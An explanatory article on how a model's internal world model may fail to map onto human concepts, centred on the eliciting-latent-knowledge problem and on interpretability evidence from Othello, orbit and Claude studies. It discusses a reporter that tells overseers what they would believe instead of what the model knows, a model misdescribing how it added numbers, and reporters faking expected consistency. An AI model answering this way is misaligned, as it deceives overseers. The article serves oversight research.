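# Ontology mismatch between a model's world model and human concepts

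## What is an ontology mismatch?

A machine-learning system that learns to predict something, such as the next frames of a video, develops internal variables that help it do so. Its world model is the part of the system that represents how the world works and what is happening in it. An ontology here is the set of variables and concepts that a person or model uses to describe the world. Two ontologies mismatch when the variables of one do not correspond in a simple way to those of the other. For example, a person describes a kitchen by its cups and chairs, while a physics simulator of the same kitchen may hold only the positions and velocities of particles. Both can predict that a dropped cup will hit the floor, but no single variable in the simulator represents the cup.

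The mismatch becomes a practical problem once people want to question such a system in their own words. Much of the current discussion starts from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend. The report is about how to train a model to tell people what it knows, including what they cannot check, a problem known as ELK. In its announcement of the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

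The report sets the problem in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A component called the predictor takes in recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions for the building's machinery, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and keeps those whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or cover the lens with a picture of it. The footage would look fine in both cases. Whether the diamond is in the room is a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor's world model as a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables, with probabilities that specify how each depends on the others. One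 node might represent the voltage on a wire, another the presence of a robber, and the nodes at the bottom represent the video.

People routinely infer latent variables. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth points out that human eyes receive only light, and that people infer trees, rocks and cars from it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Neptune stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. A variable can also be latent for two parties who receive the same data but differ greatly in how well they can interpret it. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams its laser range readings to a human operator. The operator sees every point but can't interpret any of them, while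 the drone's software may estimate the shapes and distances of nearby objects quite well.

A Bayes net predictor fixes the nodes whose values it has, here the first part of the video and the planned actions. It then computes the joint probability distribution of all the other nodes given those values, which gives it a distribution over the second part of the video. If the predicted video shows a diamond only because a robber will tamper with the camera, the joint distribution must represent the tampering somewhere, and in this sense the predictor "knows" about the theft.

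No trained network is as tidy as this Bayes net, and Christiano and colleagues expect real ones to mix many kinds of heuristics and shortcuts. They use the Bayes net anyway because they require a method to work in the worst case, whatever internal structure training produces. A method that fails on a clean Bayes net doesn't meet that standard. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train.

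### Translation as a set of functions

The report gives the human a Bayes net too, with nodes for things like robbers and diamonds. Translation means computing each human node from some subset of the predictor's nodes. If *v* stands for the values of the predictor's nodes and *h* for one human variable, the translation of *h* is a function *f* such that *h* = *f*(*v*).

In the report's example, the predictor has one node for every position (*x*, *y*, *z*), and each node's value is whatever is at that position. The human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Translating from the predictor's nodes to the human's means searching the positions for the diamond and checking which of the human's values fits its coordinates. For example, if the coordinates are inside the vault's walls, the human's node takes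 the value "in the vault".

"In a robber's pack" takes more work than the other two, because a pack moves. The function has to find the pack among the same position nodes before it can check whether the diamond is inside, so it needs a way to recognise packs, and robbers, from lists of what is where. Uncertainty adds one more step. The predictor's inference yields probabilities for many arrangements of matter, and the probability that the diamond is in a robber's pack is the sum over all the arrangements that *f* sends to that value:

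P(*h* = "in a robber's pack") = Σ P(*v* | video, actions), summed over every *v* with *f*(*v*) = "in a robber's pack".

Many arrangements correspond to the same value of the human's node. Moving the diamond by a millimetre changes several of the predictor's nodes but not the human's node. The translation therefore discards detail, and nobody could recover the coordinates from the human's node.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a stricter version of this picture, in which the translation is linear, meaning that each human feature is a weighted sum of the model's features. Cases that people understand can then determine the translation in cases they don't, provided the understood cases are varied enough. This result depends heavily on the linearity assumption. In the SmartVault, "in the vault" would satisfy the assumption because one can add up the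 diamond's presence over a fixed set of points, but "in a robber's pack" would not, because it depends jointly on the positions of the diamond and the pack.

Christiano and colleagues admit in a note that they have no precise account of what these translation functions should do or why anyone should expect to find them. Their intuition is that both models predict well, so each must correspond somehow to reality, and translation would run from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human's model. This is reasonable for diamonds, but it isn't a proof, and it leaves "correspond" unexplained.

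### Two reporters and one tampered camera

The report proposes training a second component, the reporter, to answer human questions from the predictor's internal state. The natural training data are cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two very different reporters could do well on these cases.

The direct translator computes the values of human concepts from what the predictor has inferred, using functions like the one above. The human simulator takes only the predicted video and the actions from the predictor, runs the inference a person would make on seeing them, and outputs the conclusion.

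Suppose a thief fixes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and leaves with the diamond in a pack, and no person could tell from the footage. The predictor's position nodes place the diamond in the thief's pack, but its forecast footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator looks up the coordinates and answers no. The human simulator starts from the footage, finds nothing that would make a person suspicious, and answers yes.

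A clumsy thief might let a hand appear in front of the lens and leave the picture hanging crooked. A person watching would work out what had happened, and both reporters would answer no. If all the training cases are like this, the two reporters earn the same score, so the data does not favour the direct translator. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

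This problem can arise without an ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of it while explicitly assuming that the trained system and its environment share one set of variables. Their result applies to training strategies that cannot distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training. If the grader would make mistakes somewhere outside training, such a strategy may produce what they call an evaluation simulator, even if every grade in training was correct. An evaluation simulator is the human simulator generalised to any process that grades answers.

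An ontology mismatch puts the honest reporter, the direct translator, at a disadvantage to the human simulator. The direct translator only has to look up the right node when the predictor and the human share variables, but otherwise it must contain a function for every concept it is asked about, and those functions may grow with the predictor. The human simulator's size depends only on the human's model, however strange the predictor's variables are.

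### Lower, higher and messy

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" to mean finding which features of a learned world model correspond to given human concepts. They were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of ELK this accounts for, and said it could be half or a twentieth. They describe three ways the model's ontology might differ from the human one.

A model may work at a lower level than people do. Its variables might be atoms where people speak of solid objects and fluids, or vibrating strings where physicists speak of the particles of the standard model. The SmartVault's position nodes are a mild case. This is the standard example of a mismatch and a good source of worked examples, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers it "not very likely" in practice. The report also finds it less worrying than other mismatches, because it expects the right translation to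 be relatively easy to single out, and expects ordinary science to have an unusually good chance of keeping up with the model, since people could trace how the new structures make up the old ones.

A model may also work at a higher level, forecasting observations without modeling things that people care about. The report describes a hypothetical system that makes long-range predictions about society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs or wants. One could still derive predictions about individuals from those principles, and the system should be good at forecasting what individual people will say. That skill is a hazard because a reporter attached to the system, when asked what a person wished, could learn to answer with what people would say about that person's wishes.

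The authors were by far the most worried about a mismatch that fits neither description, where the model's internal variables are not abstractions that a person would recognise. They found this hard to describe because the variables would be so unfamiliar. Their examples include rules for how to reason that are entangled with beliefs about particular things, and reasoning over a mass of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy of parts and wholes. Their evidence, as of 2021, came from the inside of large language models, where researchers could recognise some structures but not many others. They drew no firm conclusion from this. They thought such models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet located, and also that some of the processing might be alien and have no short explanation.

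The ranking is a judgment about plausibility, and the report gives no measurements to support it. It still affects how far one should trust the examples, because nearly every worked case of translation in this literature, including the diamond's coordinates, is of the lower-level kind, where a person can write the function down.

### Four ways for translation to fail

The report considers only narrow questions, which are already meaningful to people and have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. Whether a thief has quickly swapped the diamond for a fake is a narrow question, but whether it is still "the diamond" after someone has replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not. The system also does not have to explain concepts that people lack, so the reporter may omit events wholly beyond human understanding or attribute them to chance.

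The authors think narrow answers may be enough for safety, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. Even if only narrow answers are needed, translation can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

A translation from the predictor's variables to a human variable may not exist. It exists only if any two situations that differ in the human variable also differ in the predictor's variables. Distinguishing two situations helps predict the footage if they differ in facts that affect it, but may not help if they differ only in other facts. The report raises a related worry about imitative generalization, a proposal to search for the change to a person's model of the world that lets that person predict best. The worry is that the best-predicting model might drop the nodes for "diamond" and "robber".

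A translation from the model's concepts to human ones may exist but be too complex to learn or run. The report uses the example of asking how many people are in a room as the predictor's physics changes from rigid bodies to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields. Each added layer may lengthen the function that translates back to people, and the authors see no obvious upper bound on its length for mismatches in general. This matters because they want a competitive method, one that needs little more computation than training the same system without the safeguard and performs almost as well. In the worst cases they consider, specifying how to find the human concept is more complicated than specifying the whole predictor.

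Alternatively, several candidate translations may fit everything that people can check, with no way to tell which is right. The two reporters are an example. A researcher who looks inside the network can face the same problem, because a neuron that tracks the diamond and a neuron that tracks whether a person would believe in the diamond agree whenever the person is not fooled. When the candidate functions are long, a reporter may be able to construct the pattern that its evaluators hope to find. The underlying question of what makes a variable *about* diamonds is older, and is familiar from the diamond maximizer, a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. *The Pointers Problem* asks more generally which functions of which variables "(if any)" correspond to the variables in a person's head, and what "correspond" would mean.

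Sometimes a human concept corresponds to nothing in the model's world model. Wentworth gives the example of a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. That person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, and a better predictor will not help because ghosts do not exist. Friedl and colleagues set mismatch aside in their proofs, but they note as a limitation that it is unclear what an honest answer would be when the variable in question maps to nothing in the system's world model. Restricting ELK to narrow questions is meant to exclude such cases. This works only if questions that seem simple to people, such as whether a diamond is in a room or whether someone is safe, still have clear answers in the situations a powerful system might bring about.

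## Do today's models think in concepts that people lack?

Othello-GPT, a small network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, was one of the first networks whose learned world model researchers examined closely. That world model had a mild ontology mismatch, which researchers at first mistook for something more complicated. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models), to continue games with legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, such as "A4", from a vocabulary of 60, without the rules or a picture of the board.

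After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network could not simply have memorised games.

They trained probes to find out whether the network tracked the board. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, and learns to predict something from them, here whether a square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only use weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. Slightly larger, nonlinear probes brought the error down to 1.7%.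 The network seemed to store the board in a form that linear probes could not read accurately.

The explanation was that the network represented discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. These probes were 99.6% accurate, against about 75% for linear probes trained to predict black or white.

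Translating this into human terms takes one step. When black is to move, "mine" means black and "yours" means white, and when white is to move, the two swap. A weighted sum can't make this swap because a disc's colour depends on the combination of whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. The diamond in the robber's pack presents the same obstacle.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network used this board to choose moves. They pushed its activations in the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square, which should flip that disc in the network's board, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.7 when they left the activations alone.

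The board did not fully explain how the network predicted legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules might be enough once few squares are empty. Still, later work found the board in other models too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy at matching internal features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

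### Orbits without forces

A board game has a short, exact description that every player knows. Physics is a harder test, because several good descriptions can fit the same observations. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They wanted to know whether the model had also recovered Newtonian mechanics, in which masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how the bodies move next.

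They retrained the network on small sets of examples and watched how it extrapolated, rather than looking for these quantities in the activations. They reasoned that a system with a Newtonian world model should extrapolate in a Newtonian way. The examples came from simple functions of the Newtonian state, so orbits in similar states should have received similar answers. But the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

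Next they trained it to output the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives this as

F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's answers. For each of five samples of solar systems it produced a different formula. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. A comparison model with access to the true state gave Newton's law every time.

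This is good evidence that the network did not use Newton's concepts to extrapolate, but weaker evidence that it used concepts people lack. It could have relied on something close to Kepler's geometry, which people also use to describe orbits. The strange formulas describe its answers after it was retrained on forces, and symbolic regression returns some formula even when the answers follow no law. Part of the failure may come from the data. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so a record of positions contains little information about the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the force law.

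Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it had a collection of task-specific rules of thumb. This is closer to the messy mismatch that most worried Christiano and colleagues than to a clean alternative physics. But the finding may not apply to neural networks in general. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment in which a differently designed network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) returned to the same orbits because it was still unclear why the transformer had failed.

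The same test was more informative on Othello. Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to output the whole board, and the predicted boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. In other tests, several kinds of network tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. Training rewarded only legal next moves, and a transformer can look back at all the earlier moves at every turn, so there was little pressure to distinguish such positions.

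This is compatible with the 99.6% accuracy of Nanda's probes, because the two methods measure different things. The probes measure whether the board can be read from the activations, while retraining measures which distinctions the network relies on when it learns something new from few examples. Both matter for ELK, because a reporter needs the information to be present, and a reporter made by retraining the predictor on easy cases would also tend to group cases together as the predictor does.

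### Adding by one method and describing another

A model might also combine familiar quantities in an unfamiliar way. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic traced how internal features of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model affected one another as it added two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing the 5 and carrying the 1.

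People can understand every part of the calculation. "Somewhere in the nineties" and "ends in 5" are ordinary ideas, and the only surprise is that the model works them out in parallel. The model's explanation of its method is more troubling for anyone who hopes to learn a model's concepts by asking. It matched what people write about addition, which the model had plenty of chances to learn from. A human simulator would give the same kind of answer, although nobody had trained this model as a reporter. The tracing method captures only part of the computation, so the researchers may have missed other paths.

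Some networks do arithmetic in stranger ways. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes earlier work by Nanda and others on a network trained for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network converted the problem into rotation around a circle, using Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. Large language models seem to do something related. MIT researchers found that these models encode numbers along helices, which are corkscrew-shaped curves, and use them to add, according to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for artificial intelligence and physics.

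Hardly anyone would add 47 and 38 by rotating a helix, but helices and rotations are old concepts, and mathematicians could recognise them once someone had found them in a model. Recognising a model's concepts is easier in arithmetic because we know the correct answers and have plenty of mathematics to describe any procedure that produces them. We have no comparable set of descriptions for how ideas spread through a society.

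### Are models converging?

Mismatches might shrink on their own if models came to share one way of representing the world as they improved, and if people's concepts fitted into it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for such convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They reviewed many cases in which different networks represent data in similar ways. They also found that, as vision models and language models grow, the two kinds increasingly agree on which items are close together and which are far apart. For example, a large vision model might put photographs of cats and dogs nearer to each other than to photographs of bridges, and a large language model might do the same with captions. They proposed that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

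*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the idea more formally. Suppose every kind of observation comes from a hidden space *X*, with images produced by one function, *g*₁, and text by another, *g*₂. Learning then amounts to inverting these functions, and every model recovers *X* up to some transformation.

How much this hypothesis bears on ontology mismatch depends on the transformation it allows. If the transformation is a rotation or a change of scale, as many methods for comparing models assume, a single matrix can translate between two models. If any reversible function is allowed, two models could both satisfy the hypothesis while their variables differ as much as a list of particles differs from a list of cups and chairs. A translation would exist, but it might be far too long to find.

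Later work has narrowed the evidence that better models are more alike. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the finding holds only for one common measure of similarity, which lists each item's nearest neighbours in two models and counts how many appear in both lists. The paper also says there is still no consensus on what the models would be converging to. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged the original claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their challenge is that some of the apparent agreement may reflect a growing number of chance correlations. Larger models represent each item with more numbers, and with enough numbers and few items, two unrelated sets of representations can look similar by accident.

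Other critics accept the similarity but not the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the meanings captured by different models do share a stable structure, and rejects the further claim that the models are approaching reality itself. Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a distribution over events, and on this objection a distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. They also describe a world model as a space whose geometry reproduces how often pairs of events occur together compared with chance:

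PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ].

If *a* and *b* are unrelated, this is zero. Two systems could agree on every such pair in their training data and still disagree about a case unlike any in that data, such as a vault whose camera someone has tampered with in a new way.

Agreement among models is different from agreement with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the prediction that if brains share the same ideal representation as models, whatever pushes models towards it should also make them more similar to recorded brain activity. Even a clear positive result would describe only overall patterns, and would not show whether any particular human concept had a counterpart in a model.

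Evidence about particular concepts is scarcer but easier to interpret. When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. The proportion of features shared across languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which suggests that at least some human-like concepts become more general as models grow. But "small" is one of the most common adjectives in any language, so a mismatch there would be most surprising.

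### How much can people put into words?

Another approach is to take a model's activity as a whole and see how much of it anyone can describe. Sparse autoencoders are a standard tool for this. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions in a model's activations and then rebuilds each activation **a** from only a few of them:

**a** = *c*₁**d**₁ + *c*₂**d**₂ + … + **e**.

Each **d** is a direction, or feature, each *c* is how strongly that feature is present, and **e** is what the dictionary does not capture. The autoencoder does not label the features, so people or another model interpret each one by looking at the text that activates it most strongly and trying to say what the examples have in common.

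Researchers often measure **e** as a share of the variance in the activations, but that share would be a misleading measure of how much of the model people cannot describe. People may be unable to label some features inside the dictionary, while some of **e** may be noise, or familiar concepts that a larger dictionary would pick up. A study of Claude also showed in July 2026 that variance does not track importance very well.

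Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activity that it is ready to put into words. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to capture a general readiness to produce the token. Their method, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. The J-space is their name for the activity that a small number of these directions can jointly express.

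One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

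The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, but its influence was much larger than that. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's internal representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space, with about 6 or 7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped in a different sport. Swapping only the J-space part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the remainder did so in 5%.

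The lens can miss human concepts that the model uses, so it does not follow that 90% of the model is alien. When Claude continues a passage with lines of fixed width, it breaks each line in about the right place, so it must keep track of line length, which is a human concept. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the reply from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines, so the model was using line length in a form that the lens did not detect. Sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space likewise mostly represented syntax and bookkeeping.

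The division seems to depend more on how the model uses information. When the J-space was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer many factual questions, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell close to zero under the strongest suppression. Deliberate reasoning therefore depends heavily on representations connected to words, which is encouraging for people who want to follow it. Gurnee and colleagues caution that bad behaviour might bypass these representations if the model has practised it enough.

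Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some of the lists. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept without a name would show up as an odd assortment of words or as nothing. The researchers could not tell whether these lists were noise, known concepts with longer names, or real content that they failed to recognise, and they did not measure how common each was. If Claude has concepts that people lack, some of them could be in these lists.

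An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences rather than lists of words. It is one of the closest things in current research to the reporter in the ELK report. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. These were questions about instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

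They tested the oracles on secrets that appeared nowhere in the text. In one test, researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another, a model followed a hidden instruction that had reached it in code, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. In a third, models had learned facts about invented people, such as a favourite food. Given activations from a prompt containing only the person's name, the oracle got about 14% of the facts right for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

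These figures are too low to rely on a single answer, especially since the oracles often guess wrong and rarely signal doubt. They are also poor estimates of how much of a model can't be described. In the test on invented people, the models answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts were asked about in yes-or-no questions, so the facts may never have been firmly present in the activations that the oracle saw. Every secret in these tests was also an ordinary human concept, so a wrong answer shows that the oracle failed to read that concept and is not evidence of an unfamiliar one.

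### The bias in searching with human concepts

Nearly all of this research starts from concepts that people already have, which makes agreement easier to find than disagreement. A probe tests only for the concept its designer chose. It can succeed even when the model contains the information needed for that concept but never combines it, because the probe may combine it instead. Li and colleagues' linear probes had an error of about 27% even on an untrained Othello network, well below the 47% they would have got by labelling every square empty. Both Othello teams therefore went on to alter the activations and check that the predicted moves changed.

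Altering activations helps, but it shows only that the model uses something related to the human concept. As Vafa and colleagues point out, many ways of dividing up the same situations may all be readable from one set of activations, and probing doesn't show which of them the model relies on. In ordinary positions, "where the discs are" and "which moves are legal" might both seem to explain an Othello network well. Comparing two different boards that allow the same moves can distinguish these explanations, but someone has to think of making that comparison.

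The choice of subject adds to the bias. Researchers need to know the right answer to score a method, so they use board games, simulated planets and planted secrets. The tools that output words have a further problem. The lens must return tokens and an oracle must return sentences, so if a concept has no name, either may return the name of the nearest familiar concept, and a reader could easily accept it.

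Probes can also make a model look more foreign than it is. Li and colleagues' linear probes did this with Othello-GPT because they tested for black and white pieces. The same could be true of any model that seems strange today, including the orbit network, for which nobody has yet proposed better concepts to test. A failed probe is therefore not enough to show convincingly that a model has a concept people lack. Researchers would have to find activity that changes the model's predictions, show that combinations of known concepts do not account for it, and show that it helps the model get something right. Some work on the chess program AlphaZero has taken steps toward this by looking for ideas in the program's play that are missing from human games.

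## Can translation be grounded in reasoning that people can follow?

If researchers can't reliably find the representation of the diamond inside a model, they can try to train a reporter on better labels. In the SmartVault, the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well because people label only cases they can judge from the footage. The direct translator would fit better if the labels included cases where the footage would fool an observer but the labeller knew the truth.

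Christiano and colleagues searched for such labels through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the strategy would produce a reporter that gives plainly false answers. The builder then looks for a strategy that rules this reporter out. Over three rounds, the researchers gave the labeller more and more knowledge, but in each round some bad reporter still matched all the labels.

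### Labels from someone who knows the trick

In the first round, a trusted person operates the vault's machinery, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and plans an attack that uses number 9. An observer who studies the footage and the actions thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label records the tampering, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong.

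The operator's tricks don't rule out a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer. It has the same human concepts and beliefs, but it checks all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. The direct translator does no better on them. To forecast the innocent-looking footage, the predictor must have computed what vulnerability 9 would do, and Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter doing its best with human ideas would then find it too. If the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator has nothing to translate and also fails.

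No reporter could draw every conclusion available to a person. For instance, an operator might encrypt a message that would take impossibly long to decode. But the direct translator would probably fail to decode it too, so a reporter that makes its best effort may do as well as the direct translator in training.

The difference appears later, when the SmartVault's search finds an attack that uses knowledge no person has. The ELK report gives the example of a transistor effect that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. A reporter won't find this effect by searching through human ideas, however carefully, because none of them include it.

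### Extending what people know

The second proposal is to teach people about the transistors. AI assistants would help them form hypotheses, run experiments and follow arguments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". The assistants might be untrustworthy. Methods such as debate and iterated amplification try to prevent this by breaking tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check, and the authors assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work. An operator who understands the transistor effect can stage the attack and label it correctly, which rules out the reporter that answers using only what people knew before.

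The breaker replies that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments to the network's parameters to reduce its errors. Nobody has to understand an adjustment for it to help, whereas science changes people's beliefs through steps they understand. There is no particular reason why both processes should acquire the same knowledge equally efficiently.

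Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a system that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does could easily cost far more than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. Biologists might then work mainly with networks whose predictions they trust but whose workings they don't understand.

This objection applies only because the method is meant to be competitive, using only slightly more computation than ordinary training. With unlimited computation, the assistants might eventually teach people everything the predictor has learned, but within this limit the lessons would stop earlier. The surviving reporter answers as well as possible using the understanding people can reach within the limit. Its answers match every label because the labellers have the same understanding, but it misses any attack that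 takes further understanding to detect.

The AlphaFold comparison is a thought experiment, and the authors accepted that someone might show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently. A method designed for the worst case must still work if they can't. Experiments on teaching people a model's concepts can help to show how often this gap between human learning and gradient descent arises in practice.

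### A better model with no diamonds in it

Imitative generalization, the third proposal, lets gradient descent find the knowledge and then gives it to people to use. Let *z* be a change to a person's model of the world. A network learns to imitate how a person with AI assistants would forecast footage after adopting *z*, and a search looks for the *z* with the highest value of

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(later footage | earlier footage, actions, *z*),

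where the sum runs over the training videos and both probabilities are the person's. The first term rewards changes that the person finds plausible, and the second rewards accurate forecasts. A person who has adopted the winning *z* then operates the vault and labels what happened. If the search works as well as ordinary training, this person understands the transistor attack even though science would have taken too long to discover it. The labels therefore rule out the reporter that stopped at affordable science.

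The researchers would like *z* to add transistors to the person's model and leave robbers and diamonds as they were. But the second term scores only forecasts of footage, so the best *z* might replace the familiar variables with others that have no obvious connection to them. The first term discourages this, but its influence shrinks as the amount of footage grows. A person who adopted such a model could forecast what the camera will show but have no idea how to work out where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues add that the search might keep a variable called "diamond" and change its meaning. That could be worse, because people might go on labelling without noticing the change.

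This is the ontology mismatch counterexample. In the first two rounds, the labeller lacked a fact about the world, such as how transistors misbehave. Here the labeller has a model as good as the predictor's but lacks the function *f* that turns the model's variables into "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The labeller can still judge where the diamond is by using the old human model. A reporter that reasons with the best model people can understand would match those judgments, so training again fails to rule it out.

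### Would people recognise the right translation?

Christiano and colleagues did not think this settled the matter. People might understand a model they had been unable to discover, because they could watch it working. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns the simulation into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules. With the code running in front of us, we might need only a few years to match its parts to people and furniture, and the right match might be obvious once someone had found it. People could then use the match to train a reporter.

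The paper's goal was to describe how people would recognise a correct match for any model that training might produce, rather than just hope that they would know it when they saw it. Nobody would need to carry out the whole procedure, as long as there was good reason to think that a team with enough time could.

Their worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. From these counts they have inferred several kinds of object, including one they call D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally. If someone then gave them the rules for individual cells, they could look for patterns of five live cells and find one that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, as D does. If they had chosen the pattern by its size alone,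 its movement and its behaviour in collisions would be independent checks that it is D.

On this account, people recognize something when a few facts pick out a candidate and many others then turn out to fit. The ELK report suggests identifying diamonds the same way in a predictor that reasons about quarks. People could specify that a diamond is some rare arrangement of quarks, found in the earth's mantle, hard and sparkly, and search for a function that meets the description. They could then test that function against everything else they know about diamonds.

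Unfortunately, the human simulator would do well on these tests. It finds a story that fits both the footage and what people believe, so in its stories diamonds are hard and dropped objects fall to the floor. The direct translator might even do worse on some of the tests, since people are sometimes wrong about diamonds.

Comparing a reporter's answers across similar cases would make cheating harder. If a reporter describes tampering when a thief's hand is visible but denies it in an almost identical theft where the hand is out of shot, people have reason to be suspicious. But a reporter could learn to look consistent under every comparison that people know how to make. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call their overall argument on this point far from watertight.

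They had more hope of distinguishing the reporters by the reason their answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. The predictor might have one neuron for each of these facts, with a strong connection between the two. The direct translator would then give consistent answers just by reading both neurons, while the human simulator would make its answers consistent through its own inference.

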